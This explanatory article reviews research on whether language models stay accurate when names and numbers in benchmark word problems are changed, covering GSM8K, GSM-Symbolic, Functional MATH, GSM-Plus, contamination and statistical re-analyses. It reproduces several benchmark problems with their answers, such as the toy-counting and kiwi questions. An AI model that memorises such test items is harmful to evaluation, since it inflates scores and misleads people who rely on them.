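# Sensitivity of language models to proper names and numbers

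## What it means to swap a name or a number in a test question

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a passage continues. With enough training it can also answer questions, and researchers use standard sets of questions to measure how well it does. One way to check those measurements is to change a person's name or a quantity in the questions and ask them again. Some models that answered the original correctly get the changed version wrong, even though the method of solution is the same. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and what it means. Most of the early work used school arithmetic, where the right answer is easy to recompute after a change. Later work applies the idea to fields such as medicine and finance.

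### Benchmark scores and contamination

Researchers call a standard set of questions a benchmark. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, defines one as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon of interest. One of its examples is GSM8K, the source of most of the questions in the early experiments. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the task is to answer short word problems from school mathematics. The metric is exact match, which counts the final number as either right or wrong, and the score is the percentage of questions the model gets right.

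*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 problems written by people. Most are for training models, and the rest are for testing them. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic to solve. The training and test problems are both public, along with their worked solutions.

A test score is useful mainly as evidence of how a model would do on other questions. That evidence is weaker when the test is public, because models train on text from the internet, where the questions are posted. Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual routes: scraped copies of the benchmark's files, blog posts and teaching materials that reproduce the problems, collections of sample questions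 and answers for later training, and deliberate inclusion by developers who want a higher leaderboard rank. Paraphrases and translations of test questions also count as copies, because they preserve the structure of the problem.

Training data can overlap heavily with benchmarks. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports a search of open training collections for benchmark questions. In one collection, the search flagged 27.70% of the entries of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested the effect on scores with two copies of the same model. One was trained on 15,000 clean examples, and the other on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six whole benchmarks. The first averaged 42.47% on those benchmarks, and the second averaged 53.27%.

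Contamination does not always inflate a score. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Llemma models' scores show almost no inflation, even though their published training data contain a few GSM8K questions. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) warns that a recent publication date does not guarantee that a test is free of contamination.

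### The toy-counting problem

In one GSM8K problem, Sophie gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She has also bought a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total number of toys to 62. How many balls came in the tube? The other toys add up to 31 + 8 + 9 = 48, so the tube held 62 − 48 = 14 balls.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses this problem to show how it turns a question into a template. A template replaces the names and numbers with variables and adds rules on which values are allowed. It also needs a worked solution using these variables, so that a program can compute the right answer for each set of values (*LPDS*, 2026). Filling in the template with new values produces a variant of the original question.

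A name swap changes only a proper name. If Sophie becomes Grace, the answer is still 14. But the permitted names have to fit the pronoun, because the text later refers to "her" nephew.

A number swap changes only numerical values, and usually the answer with them. With 35 blocks in place of 31, the tube holds 10 balls. With 47 blocks, the toys other than the balls number 64, two more than the total, so the tube would have to hold −2 balls. Number swaps therefore need rules that exclude impossible values. In their template, Mirzadeh and colleagues let each of the three known counts vary from 5 to 100 and require that these counts and the answer add up to the total. Problems that involve sharing also need a rule that makes the division come out whole. Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, avoid this by leaving out problems whose solutions involve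 division, and they forbid negative values at every intermediate step as well as in the answer.

The rules also determine how hard the variants are. The toy template allows totals from 100 to 500 and answers from 85 to 200. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR Blogposts article by Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, points out that the original total of 62 and answer of 14 are outside those ranges. The template therefore cannot produce the question it came from. One variant it can produce has 72 blocks, 58 animals, 91 rings and 350 toys in all, which leaves 129 balls. The reasoning is identical, but the solver now has to work with three-digit numbers.

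### Names that matter and names that do not

In the toy problem, "Sophie" is an arbitrary label used to refer to the same person in several sentences, and any other name would work equally well. Other names carry information that the answer depends on. The answer to "How old was Napoleon when he died?" changes if Napoleon is replaced with Mozart. Whether a patient can safely take aspirin depends on whether their other drug is warfarin or paracetamol.

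Whether swapping a name changes the answer depends more on the question than on the name. In one problem by Zhang and colleagues, a man named Lee buys 6 shares of Delta stock at $40 each, and the solver must find the price per share that would earn him $24. The answer is $44 whatever the company, real or invented, because the question supplies every fact the solver needs. In a question about Delta's debts, swapping the company could change the answer.

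Swapping a name is guaranteed to leave the answer unchanged only if the name is an arbitrary label. Swapping an informative name may also leave the answer unchanged, as when a drug's brand name replaces its generic name, but the tester has to confirm this case by case. Studies also differ in what they count as a name. Mirzadeh and colleagues include places, foods and currencies as well as people, so their "names only" results cover more than changes like Sophie to Grace.

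### What the model reads

Language models process text in units called tokens, so swapping a name or a number may change the input more than it appears to. A common word is usually one token, while a rare name or a long number is usually several. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023), a study of older models, found that first names stored as a single token were on average more frequent in the training text than names split into several.

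Models differ in how they split numbers into tokens. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), the Qwen models and early Llama models use one token per digit, whereas newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of up to three digits, so 62 and 350 are one token each. A model that groups digits in threes from the left splits 1350 into 135 and 0, which obscures the place value of the digits. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) found that leading models need to write out a lot of working even for basic calculations, and that splitting numbers makes this worse.

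### Set-up errors and arithmetic errors

Solving a word problem means choosing the right operations and then carrying them out. A solver who adds all four numbers and answers 110, or who subtracts only the blocks from 62 and answers 31, has made a set-up error. A solver who correctly writes 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) but gets 24 has made an arithmetic error. Exact-match scoring marks all three answers wrong without distinguishing between the two kinds of error.

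Two studies separated mistakes in planning a solution from mistakes in carrying it out. Shrestha and colleagues had a second model translate each wrong solution into computer code and ran it. If the code gave the right answer, the plan had been sound and the mistake lay in the calculation or in miscopying a number. In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked models separately for the expression that solves a problem and for its value. The seven models they tested without chain of thought (CoT), the practice of writing out steps, were consistently better at producing the expression than at evaluating it. When models don't write out their steps, a low score on word problems may therefore owe more to poor calculation than to poor understanding.

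### Three explanations of a variant gap

The variant gap is a model's accuracy on the original questions minus its accuracy on their variants, in percentage points. Three explanations for this gap recur in the literature, and they predict different results for different kinds of change.

A model may have memorised test items. Swapping numbers is a good way to check, because the remembered answer is now wrong, and a model that gives it anyway is probably recalling the original. Swapping names is less useful because the remembered answer is still correct, so accuracy falls only if recall depends on the exact wording. Memorisation should also lead to lower scores on newly written questions of equal difficulty, since the model has no stored answers to them. Zhang and colleagues tested this with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems matched to GSM8K in estimated number of steps and size of answer.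 People given fifteen minutes solved about as many new problems as old ones (4.36 against 4.07 on average). Some models did up to 8% worse on the new set, though the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to drop more, but the correlation was modest (0.36), and the researchers doubted that contamination fully explained the drops. Developers may also have trained on similar problems, or kept whichever version of a model scored best on the benchmark. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) still cites lower scores on variants as a sign that memorisation accounts for some of the performance on GSM8K.

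Another possibility is that the variants are harder. If so, swapping names should not affect accuracy. Swapping numbers should lower accuracy when the new numbers are larger or more awkward, but the loss should disappear if the rules for choosing them keep the arithmetic equally easy or if the model has a calculator. New questions of matched difficulty should show no gap, and a model that never saw the benchmark should lose as much accuracy on the variants as one that did. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, compared the integers in the two sets of questions and found that those in the GSM-Symbolic variants tend to be larger, which gives this explanation at least some support.

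The remaining explanation is that unfamiliar names or values disturb reasoning that is otherwise sound. With names, this would be an instance of the familiarity effect, in which a model does better on text about entities that appeared in its training data than on the same text about invented ones. The effect of a swap would then depend on the new name or number. Replacing Sophie with Grace should not affect accuracy, but a rare or made-up name might lower it. Changing 31 blocks to 35 should also make no difference, while changing 31 to three million should cause more mistakes. A calculator would not prevent all of these, because some would be errors in setting up the problem. Shrestha and colleagues found more set-up errors with larger numbers in eight of the nine models they tested, all except GPT-4o.

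| Explanation | Name swap (arbitrary label) | Number swap | Newly written questions, equal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised test items | Little or no drop, unless recall needs the exact wording | Drop, sometimes with the old answer repeated | Drop |
| Harder variants | No drop | Drop only if the arithmetic is harder; mostly arithmetic errors | No drop |
| Unfamiliar names or values | Drop for rare or invented names | Drop for unusual values; some set-up errors | No drop if names and values are ordinary |

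More than one of these explanations can be true of the same model. All three predict lower accuracy when the numbers become much larger, so that test does little to distinguish them. Researchers can learn more by swapping in common names, or numbers of the same size that leave the arithmetic no harder.

### Brittle generalisation

Mirzadeh and colleagues found lower accuracy on number-swapped questions for most of the models they tested. Partly from this, they hypothesised that current models are incapable of genuine logical reasoning and instead try to "replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data". A weaker claim is that models generalise in a brittle way: they learn methods, not just answers, but the methods work reliably only on questions close to those in their training data. Brittle generalisation would show up as errors in setting up the problem, even on variants whose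 arithmetic is no harder than the original's.

A variant gap alone does not establish even this limited claim, because it could consist entirely of arithmetic errors, which people who understand a problem also make when the numbers change. The cause may also differ between models. When Długosz and colleagues had models write code and let a computer do the calculating, the gap for phi-2, a small Microsoft model, was no longer statistically significant. The gap for Google's gemma-2b also lost significance when the worked examples in the prompt listed the known quantities under a separate heading, which suggests the model had trouble keeping track of what each number referred to.

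The gap between a model's scores on old and new questions is also a poor measure of how many problems it can solve. Phi-2 did 6% worse on Zhang and colleagues' new questions than on GSM8K, but it still solved more than half of them, and they could not have been in its training data. Contamination had perhaps inflated its GSM8K score, but it could evidently do a fair amount of school arithmetic without relying on memorized questions.

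The absence of a gap can also have more than one explanation. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) counts as contamination any training on material drawn from the same source as the test, even if no question appears in both. GSM-Symbolic's hundred templates are public, and a model trained on enough of their variants might do well on new ones because it had learned a hundred solution procedures. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a rerun with newer models, concludes that the 2024 observations no longer describe the leading systems. Better problem-solving is the most natural explanation, though exposure to the templates may have contributed.

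## School arithmetic problems rewritten from templates

The best-known test of name and number swaps is GSM-Symbolic, which a team mostly from Apple released in October 2024 and presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. Two other groups had published rewritten mathematics benchmarks in February 2024. The groups rewrote and scored the questions differently, so their headline figures are not comparable. All results below are for models from 2024 or earlier.

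### Functional MATH

MATH is a benchmark with 5,000 test problems in high-school mathematics, most of them harder than those in GSM8K. *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (Srivastava, B and colleagues, 2024) rewrites 2,060 of the MATH problems as short computer programs. Each program picks new values, writes the text of the question and computes the answer. One original problem is to find the probability that the two Es in SIXTEEN are not next to each other after the letters are shuffled. For a string of n letters with exactly two Es, the answer is (n − 2)/n, so SIXTEEN gives 5/7. The program replaces SIXTEEN with made-up strings of 6 to 16 letters. GPT-4 solved the original and one of three variants.

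A model got credit for a problem only if it solved the original and all three variants. This is a strict form of all-variants accuracy, the share of templates for which a model answers every tested variant correctly. GPT-4 solved 25.98% of the original problems, but only 10.82% under this rule. The researchers call the relative loss, 58.35%, the reasoning gap and treat it as a measure of memorisation. The other models they tested lost more, up to 80.31%.

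The measure probably overstates memorisation, because it can't fall below zero and ordinary slips increase it. A model that has memorised nothing and has a 90% chance of solving any version of any problem will get all four versions right about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), a relative loss of 27% from 90%. The models also had to answer without writing out their steps, and Srivastava and colleagues expected smaller gaps with better prompting. They warn that the programs occasionally produced numbers of ten or more digits.

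One of their published programs, which generates variants of a problem about two spinners, has a further flaw. It can add numbers to the first spinner without changing the four sections stated in the text, so "no solution" may have been a reasonable reply to some variants. GPT-4 gave that reply to all three, and the researchers concluded that its correct answer to the original had been spurious.

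### GSM-Plus

In *GSM-Plus*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 instead of templates to rewrite each of the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K in eight ways. People then corrected 18.85% of the rewrites. Three of the eight changes affect only numbers: substituting a number with the same number of digits, adding digits (16 eggs become 1,600), and converting whole numbers to decimals or fractions. The other five, none of which swaps names, add a step, reverse the question, rephrase it, insert a distraction, or remove a fact that the solver needs.

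GPT-4's accuracy fell from 93.25% on the originals to 85.58% across the eight kinds of rewrite. Substituting numbers of the same length had almost no effect on the 25 models tested, and a few did slightly better. This is evidence that the models were not mostly recalling stored answers. Decimals and fractions lowered accuracy more, though some of these rewrites changed more than the number. In one, "18 minutes longer" became "1.8 times longer", which requires multiplication instead of addition.

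Li and colleagues also tested three people on 50 of the original questions and their rewrites. The participants scored 96.77% on the originals and 98.75% on the rewrites, so the changes apparently made the problems no harder for people. However, these scores are not quite consistent with the reported 92.11% share of cases in which people answered both an original question and its rewrite correctly, because they imply a share of at least 95.5%.

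### The design of GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh and colleagues picked 100 questions at random from the GSM8K test set and turned each into a template, as in the toy-counting problem. Automated checks confirmed that no original value remained in the template's text, that the original values met conditions such as dividing evenly, and that the template's solution gave the original answer. The check on conditions apparently did not cover the ranges of allowed values, since the toy template cannot produce the original problem.

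People read ten random variants from each template. After running the models, the researchers also reviewed any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. This would catch many broken questions, but not those that were merely harder than the original.

The researchers generated 50 variants from each of the 100 templates, for 5,000 questions in all. They divided these into 50 sets, each containing one variant of every template. Each model therefore has 50 scores on nominally the same test, plus a score on the 100 original questions.

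The 25 models included open ones with roughly 2 to 27 billion parameters and four from OpenAI: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini and o1-preview. The prompt contained an instruction to solve problems step by step as an expert, eight GSM8K questions with worked solutions, and then the new question. The main tests all used the same eight examples. All models except the two o1 models always chose the most probable next token, so differences between a model's 50 scores come from the questions and not from random choices in its output. OpenAI did not let users control this setting for the o1 models.

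### Spread between sets and gaps by model

Scores varied considerably from set to set. Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst, and the gap for Phi-3.5-mini was about 15 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that a single GSM8K score is therefore unreliable, and that a distribution of scores over many variants describes a model better.

They also found that models usually scored above the centre of this distribution on the original questions. They counted 21 of the 25 models that did so. Including GPT-4o, whose original score was 0.1 points above its variant mean, would raise the count to 22. If the originals were just another set of variants, scores on them should be above the centre about as often as below it. The researchers suggest that some of the test questions may have leaked into the training data.

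The appendix gives results for every model, but some of the entries look wrong. In five cases, a base model and the version trained further to follow instructions have the same mean and spread (the standard deviation over the 50 sets) on the variants, to the last reported decimal. Someone probably entered one set of results twice. If these entries were correct, the base model Gemma-7b would have a gap of 24.4 points, and Llama3-8b would score 13.6 points higher on the variants than on the originals. The table below leaves out the base model from each of the five pairs.

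| Model | Originals (%) | Variants, mean (%) | Spread (points) | Variant gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 3.56 | 11.6 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 | 3.47 | 11.5 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 2.99 | 7.9 |
| Gemma-7b-it | 33.0 | 25.6 | 3.25 | 7.4 |
| Mistral-7b-v0.1 | 48.0 | 41.1 | 3.36 | 6.9 |
| Phi-3-medium | 89.0 | 82.5 | 2.86 | 6.5 |
| Mathstral-7b | 80.0 | 74.0 | 3.49 | 6.0 |
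| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.3 | 56.0 | 50.0 | 3.49 | 6.0 |
| Gemma2-2b-it | 46.0 | 40.1 | 3.04 | 5.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 3.38 | 5.9 |
| Phi-3-small | 89.0 | 83.7 | 2.65 | 5.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 2.94 | 4.3 |
| Mistral-7b-v0.3 | 44.0 | 40.0 | 4.43 | 4.0 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0 | 88.3 | 2.56 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 2.02 | 3.3 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 1.82 | 3.3 |
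| Gemma-2b-it | 11.0 | 8.2 | 2.21 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 1.87 | 0.1 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 2.94 | −0.6 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 1.58 | −1.5 |

Twelve of the 20 gaps are between 3 and 7 points. Only two are larger than 10, and both belong to fairly weak models. GPT-4o did as well on the variants as on the originals, and Llama3-8b-instruct and o1-mini did slightly better on the variants.

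Mirzadeh and colleagues state that every model's performance drops on the variants. Their chart compares each model's score on the variants with its score on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, most of which have no template. By that comparison, o1-mini loses 0.6 points, but it gains 1.5 points over its score on the 100 questions that the variants came from. The second comparison is better because it holds the problems constant.

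The researchers found that for most models, though not for GPT-4o or Llama3-8b-instruct, the 50 variant scores differed from the original score by more than chance would explain. The ICLR Blogposts article disputes this finding on statistical grounds.

### Changing only names, only numbers, or both

Mirzadeh and colleagues made separate sets with new names only and with new numbers only to see which change was responsible. They show results for six models. The figures in brackets are again standard deviations.

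| Model | Originals | Names only | Numbers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 88.6 (2.0) | 83.1 (2.2) | 79.1 (3.0) |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 75.6 (2.1) | 75.5 (3.1) | 74.6 (2.9) |
| Phi-3-medium | 89.0 | 91.8 (1.7) | 89.0 (2.3) | 82.5 (2.9) |
| Phi-3-small | 89.0 | 88.4 (1.8) | 83.7 (2.4) | 83.7 (2.6) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 89.1 (1.8) | 84.9 (2.4) | 82.1 (3.4) |
| Mathstral-7b | 80.0 | 81.0 (1.3) | 77.3 (2.0) | 74.0 (3.5) |

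Swapping names did not hurt performance on average. Five of the six models scored slightly higher with the new names, and Phi-3-small scored 0.6 points lower. This is evidence against the idea that these models relied on the exact wording of the questions. The new names were common ones, so the result may not apply to rare or invented names.

Number swaps lowered the scores of four models by 2.7 to 5.3 points, while Phi-3-medium's score stayed the same and Llama3-8b-instruct's rose. Scores also varied more between sets than they had with name swaps. Memorised answers or harder arithmetic could explain the losses. Counting how many wrong answers matched the answer to the original question could help distinguish these explanations, but Mirzadeh and colleagues do not report this count.

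Changing names and numbers together produced a puzzlingly large drop in scores. On average, scores rose 1.3 points from the original when only the names changed and fell 2.3 points when only the numbers changed. If these effects simply added up, changing both would have lowered scores by about one point, but they fell by 5.2. Phi-3-medium is the clearest case, since neither change alone lowered its score but the two together lowered it by 6.5 points. Perhaps small changes that are harmless separately become harmful in combination. The numbers in the combined sets may also have been harder. The researchers present the result as a gradual decline from names to numbers to both, and do not discuss why changing names lowered scores once the numbers had also changed.

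The researchers did examine whether the arithmetic was to blame. They had kept the number ranges close to the original values but had to widen them somewhat to get 50 variants from every template, so the variants have more three-digit answers than GSM8K and fewer with one or two digits. Gemma2-9b-it answered plain questions such as "What is x plus y?" correctly at least 98.6% of the time when the answer had up to three digits. The researchers also extracted the equations from its written solutions and found that the two sides were equal in 98.9% of the equations on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic.

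That small difference matters because one wrong equation is usually enough to spoil an answer. If a problem takes four calculations and errors are independent, the chance of getting all four right is 95.7% at the first rate and 93.4% at the second. By this rough estimate, arithmetic errors account for about 2 of Gemma2-9b-it's 8 lost points. The rest could come from set-up errors or miscopied numbers, which the check would miss because an equation with the wrong quantities can still balance.

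### Extra steps and irrelevant clauses

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made versions of the templates with one clause removed, one added or two added. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. One extra clause lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes, which makes the answer $24. A second takes 25% off any bill over $10, which makes it $18. With two extra clauses, Gemma2-9b-it's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 41.8% and GPT-4o's from 94.9% to 88.0%, while o1-preview's rose slightly, from 92.7% to 94.0%. The extra clauses add operations, which number swaps do not, and any solver that sometimes makes mistakes can be expected to be less accurate on longer problems.

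GSM-NoOp, the last of the datasets, adds a statement that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Compared with the full GSM8K test, accuracy fell by 65.7 percentage points for Phi-3-mini, 32.0 for GPT-4o and 17.5 for o1-preview.

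The drop for Phi-3-mini is the largest in the paper, but GSM-NoOp does not measure sensitivity to names or numbers. Swapping a name or number leaves the role of every quantity unchanged, whereas GSM-NoOp adds a quantity that the solver has to decide whether to use. A model could be unaffected by changes to names and numbers and still fail this test by treating every fact in the problem as relevant, as facts in school problems usually are. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* retested the GSM-NoOp claim, among others, on 2026 models.

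### The argument for pattern matching

From these results, Mirzadeh and colleagues infer that the models do not reason in a formal sense. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Reasoning means applying logical steps to reach a new goal, as opposed to imitating steps seen before.
2. New names and numbers leave the necessary steps unchanged.
3. A solver that reasons should therefore do equally well on every set of variants.
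4. The models' accuracy differed between sets, and most did worse on the variants than on the originals.
5. The models are therefore probably matching each question to similar ones in their training data and imitating the solutions.

The argument assumes that a solver that reasons almost never makes random mistakes. In a revised version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues say explicitly that a "true reasoner" should get the same result on every renamed version of a problem as on the original. They concede that people are not perfectly consistent, but believe people vary extremely little on problems this simple. Li and colleagues' three human solvers missed about 3% of the original questions. If a person made random mistakes at that rate, their scores on sets of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. When only the names were changed, the six models' scores had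 standard deviations of 1.3 to 2.1 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues describe this as more variation than they would expect from a schoolchild who understood the mathematics.

It also assumes that the variants are no harder than the originals. The arithmetic check supports this only in part, and only for the models it covered. GSM-Plus gives some reason to doubt it, because accuracy barely fell when numbers were replaced with others of the same digit length. But the two studies mostly tested different models, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

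Even if both assumptions hold, pattern matching is only one possible explanation. The researchers also raise the possibility of contamination, which could inflate the original scores of a model that reasons fairly well. A model might also use the right method but sometimes assign numbers to the wrong objects. The results do suggest that many of the smaller models were less reliable than their GSM8K scores implied, which fits all three explanations.

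The argument is weakest for the best models tested. GPT-4o showed no meaningful gap between the originals and the variants, and o1-mini did better on the variants. Step 4 therefore hardly applies to these models, although their scores had a spread of less than two points. For them, the case for pattern matching rests mainly on GSM-NoOp.

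## Statistical re-analyses and reruns of the arithmetic tests

Two groups have re-examined the main GSM-Symbolic results. In an ICLR Blogposts article, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov applied standard statistical tests to the published scores. Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the 25 models. Both groups argue that the evidence for a gap between scores on the original questions and on the variants is weaker than Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested, though neither shows that the gap is zero. Both also argue that larger numbers in the variants may account for part of the gap.

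### Why scores differ from set to set

Mirzadeh and colleagues thought it notable that a model's score varied across 50 sets of questions built from the same templates. Ivanova and colleagues point out that scores would vary by chance even if the model answered each question correctly with the same probability p, independently of the others. The number of correct answers out of N would then follow a binomial distribution with standard deviation √(N × p × (1 − p)). For sets of 100 questions, that is 5 points at 50% accuracy, 4 points at 80% and 2.2 points at 95%.

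The published spreads are all smaller than this. Gemma2-9b-it averaged 79.1%, which gives a spread of 4.1 points under the formula, but its actual spread was 3.0. GPT-4o's actual spread was 1.9 points, compared with 2.2 under the formula. The difference of more than 12 points between Gemma2-9b's best and worst sets is also unremarkable. In 50 draws from a bell curve, the highest and lowest are on average about 4.5 standard deviations apart, or 13 to 14 points here.

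The spreads are probably smaller than the formula predicts because every set uses the same 100 templates. A model that always solves 60 of them, never solves 20, and has an even chance on each of the other 20 would average 70%, for which the formula gives a spread of 4.6 points. But its results would vary only on those last 20 questions, so the true spread would be 2.2 points.

The binomial model describes how much scores should vary, but not why a particular answer changes. Most of the models answered without random choices, so when one solved one version of a problem and failed another, the change in the text must have caused the different result. Ivanova and colleagues suggest that arithmetic errors are a likely cause. They gave two small models plain addition questions, and both became less accurate as the numbers got longer. That effect can't explain the variation when only the names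 change. The variation on name swaps is therefore evidence of some sensitivity to wording, but not of more inconsistency than occasional mistakes would produce.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also found that the spread grew as they added clauses to the problems, and took this as a sign that pattern matching was becoming harder. Ivanova and colleagues reply that the spread grows automatically as accuracy falls towards 50%. This explains much of the increase but apparently not all of it. With two extra clauses, Phi-3.5-mini's scores had a standard deviation of 6.3 points, above the maximum of 5 for 100 independent answers. Either the answers within a set were correlated or those sets had fewer than 100 questions.

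### Tests of each model's gap

Mirzadeh and colleagues used a one-sample t-test to check whether the gap between a model's original and variant scores was larger than chance would explain. The test compares the average of the 50 variant scores with the original score, which it treats as exact. Phi-3.5-mini scored 88.0% on the original questions and averaged 82.1% on the variants. The average of 50 scores has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of only about half a point, so the 5.9-point gap is more than ten standard errors. But the 88.0% comes from just 100 questions and has a standard error of more than 3 points. When the test includes that error, the gap is less than two standard errors and falls short of the usual threshold for significance.

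Ivanova and colleagues instead used Fisher's exact test, which compares the numbers of right and wrong answers in the two groups and allows for chance in both. At the 5% level, three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants: Gemma-7b, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2. Llama3-8b did significantly better. The other 21 showed no significant difference.

The results for Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b are probably artefacts of the duplicated entries in the published scores. When Długosz and colleagues retested the models, Gemma-7b's gap was 0.3 points, compared with 24.4 in the published scores. Llama3-8b scored 7.6 points lower on the variants, whereas in the published scores it was 13.6 points higher.

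The 21 models with non-significant results may still have had gaps. With only 100 original questions, a model that scores around 80% needs a gap of about 8 points to reach significance in this kind of test. Most of the published gaps were between 3 and 7 points, so the test would usually miss them even if they were real.

A test that pools the models can detect a smaller effect than a test of one model. Ivanova and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the gaps by size and checks whether the larger ones mostly point the same way. Including related models would count the same evidence several times, so they picked one from each of seven families. The two-sided p-value (the probability of a result at least this lopsided if there were no true difference) was 0.047 with the largest model from each family and 0.078 with the smallest. They describe this as weak evidence that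 models do worse on the variants.

All seven models answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happen to have easier numbers than their variants, every model will tend to be less accurate on the variants. That drop would be real, but it would not be a sign of memorisation or poor reasoning.

### The reply from the Apple team

In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They do not find it useful to treat each answer as a coin toss with a fixed chance of success, because this ignores how the model did on the original question. They prefer to check whether a model gets the same result on the original question and all its renamed versions, as their "true reasoner" would. They report that Gemma2-9b did not, and that other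 models were similar.

This comparison uses information that averages hide. Two models could both score 80% on the originals and on the variants, even if one solves the same problems every time and the other solves different ones. But under this standard, a model that failed the original should also fail every renamed version, which is unreasonable. A student who gets the original wrong through a slip will probably solve most of the renamed versions, and that doesn't indicate poor understanding. It is more reasonable to expect a model that solved the original to solve every renamed version, but only a solver that never slips could always do so, and Mirzadeh and colleagues did not measure how often people slip.

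The disagreement is partly about what the experiment was meant to show. The statistical criticism applies directly to the claim that models do worse on new versions of old questions. To show instead that models answer less consistently than someone who understands the problem, the experiment would mainly need a comparison with people on the same renamed questions.

### Larger numbers in the variants

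Ivanova and colleagues estimated how much accuracy is affected by the toy template's inability to produce the original question. They proposed ranges that include the original values, such as 4 to 40 bouncy balls instead of 85 to 200, and used their addition test to predict how often a model would get all three calculations in the problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the prediction was 86.6% with their ranges and 82.1% with the published ones, a difference of 4.5 points, which is close to the model's actual gap of 5.9 points. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the predictions were 99.0% and 98.2%, so the larger numbers should barely affect its accuracy.

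The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, because these figures come from one template and those for Phi-3.5-mini look too pessimistic. The model scored 88.0% on the original questions, which take two to eight steps. That would be surprising if it had only an 86.6% chance of getting three small sums right. It may well calculate more reliably when it writes out a solution than when it answers bare addition questions.

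Długosz and colleagues checked whether the toy template was typical. They extracted every whole number written in digits from the 100 originals and the 5,000 variants, and compared the two distributions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test measures the largest gap between the two sets in the share of numbers at or below any given value. That gap was 12 percentage points (a statistic of 0.12), and the variants' numbers tended to be larger. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range of numbers "does not increase significantly".

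### A rerun with 20 open models

A shift towards larger numbers matters only if it lowers accuracy, and the published averages don't show whether it does. Długosz and colleagues therefore reran the models to get each model's answer to every question. They left out OpenAI's four models and Phi-3-small, so they tested only open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, none newer than the original study.

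Many scores differed from the published ones, possibly because the developers had updated the model files. The average gap was similar, at 5.3 points compared with 5.9 for the same 20 models in the original paper, but the gaps for individual models changed much more. Phi-2's gap grew from 11.6 to 20.3 points, and Llama3-8b-instruct went from a gain of 0.6 points on the variants to a loss of 7.1.

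The researchers analysed the answers with a mixed model, a statistical method for grouped data, written as Correct ~ Variant + (1|Id). "Correct" is whether the answer was right, "Variant" is whether the question was a variant or an original, and "Id" is the template. The term (1|Id) gives each template its own level of difficulty. The model in effect compares each variant with its original, so differences in difficulty between problems don't obscure the gap in accuracy between variants and originals.

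The result is an odds ratio, which is the odds of a correct answer on a variant divided by the odds on its original. A ratio of 1 means the odds are equal. Phi-2's ratio was 0.23, so if it had an 80% chance of solving an original (odds of 4 to 1), it would have about a 48% chance of solving a variant of the same problem.

Eight of the 20 models had a significant gap at the 5% level. A simple comparison of the same percentages, ignoring templates, would have found only two of them (Phi-2 and Gemma-2b), so the mixed model was better at detecting gaps. But 20 tests at the 5% level should be expected to produce about one false positive. The researchers also applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests, and only Phi-2's gap remained significant.

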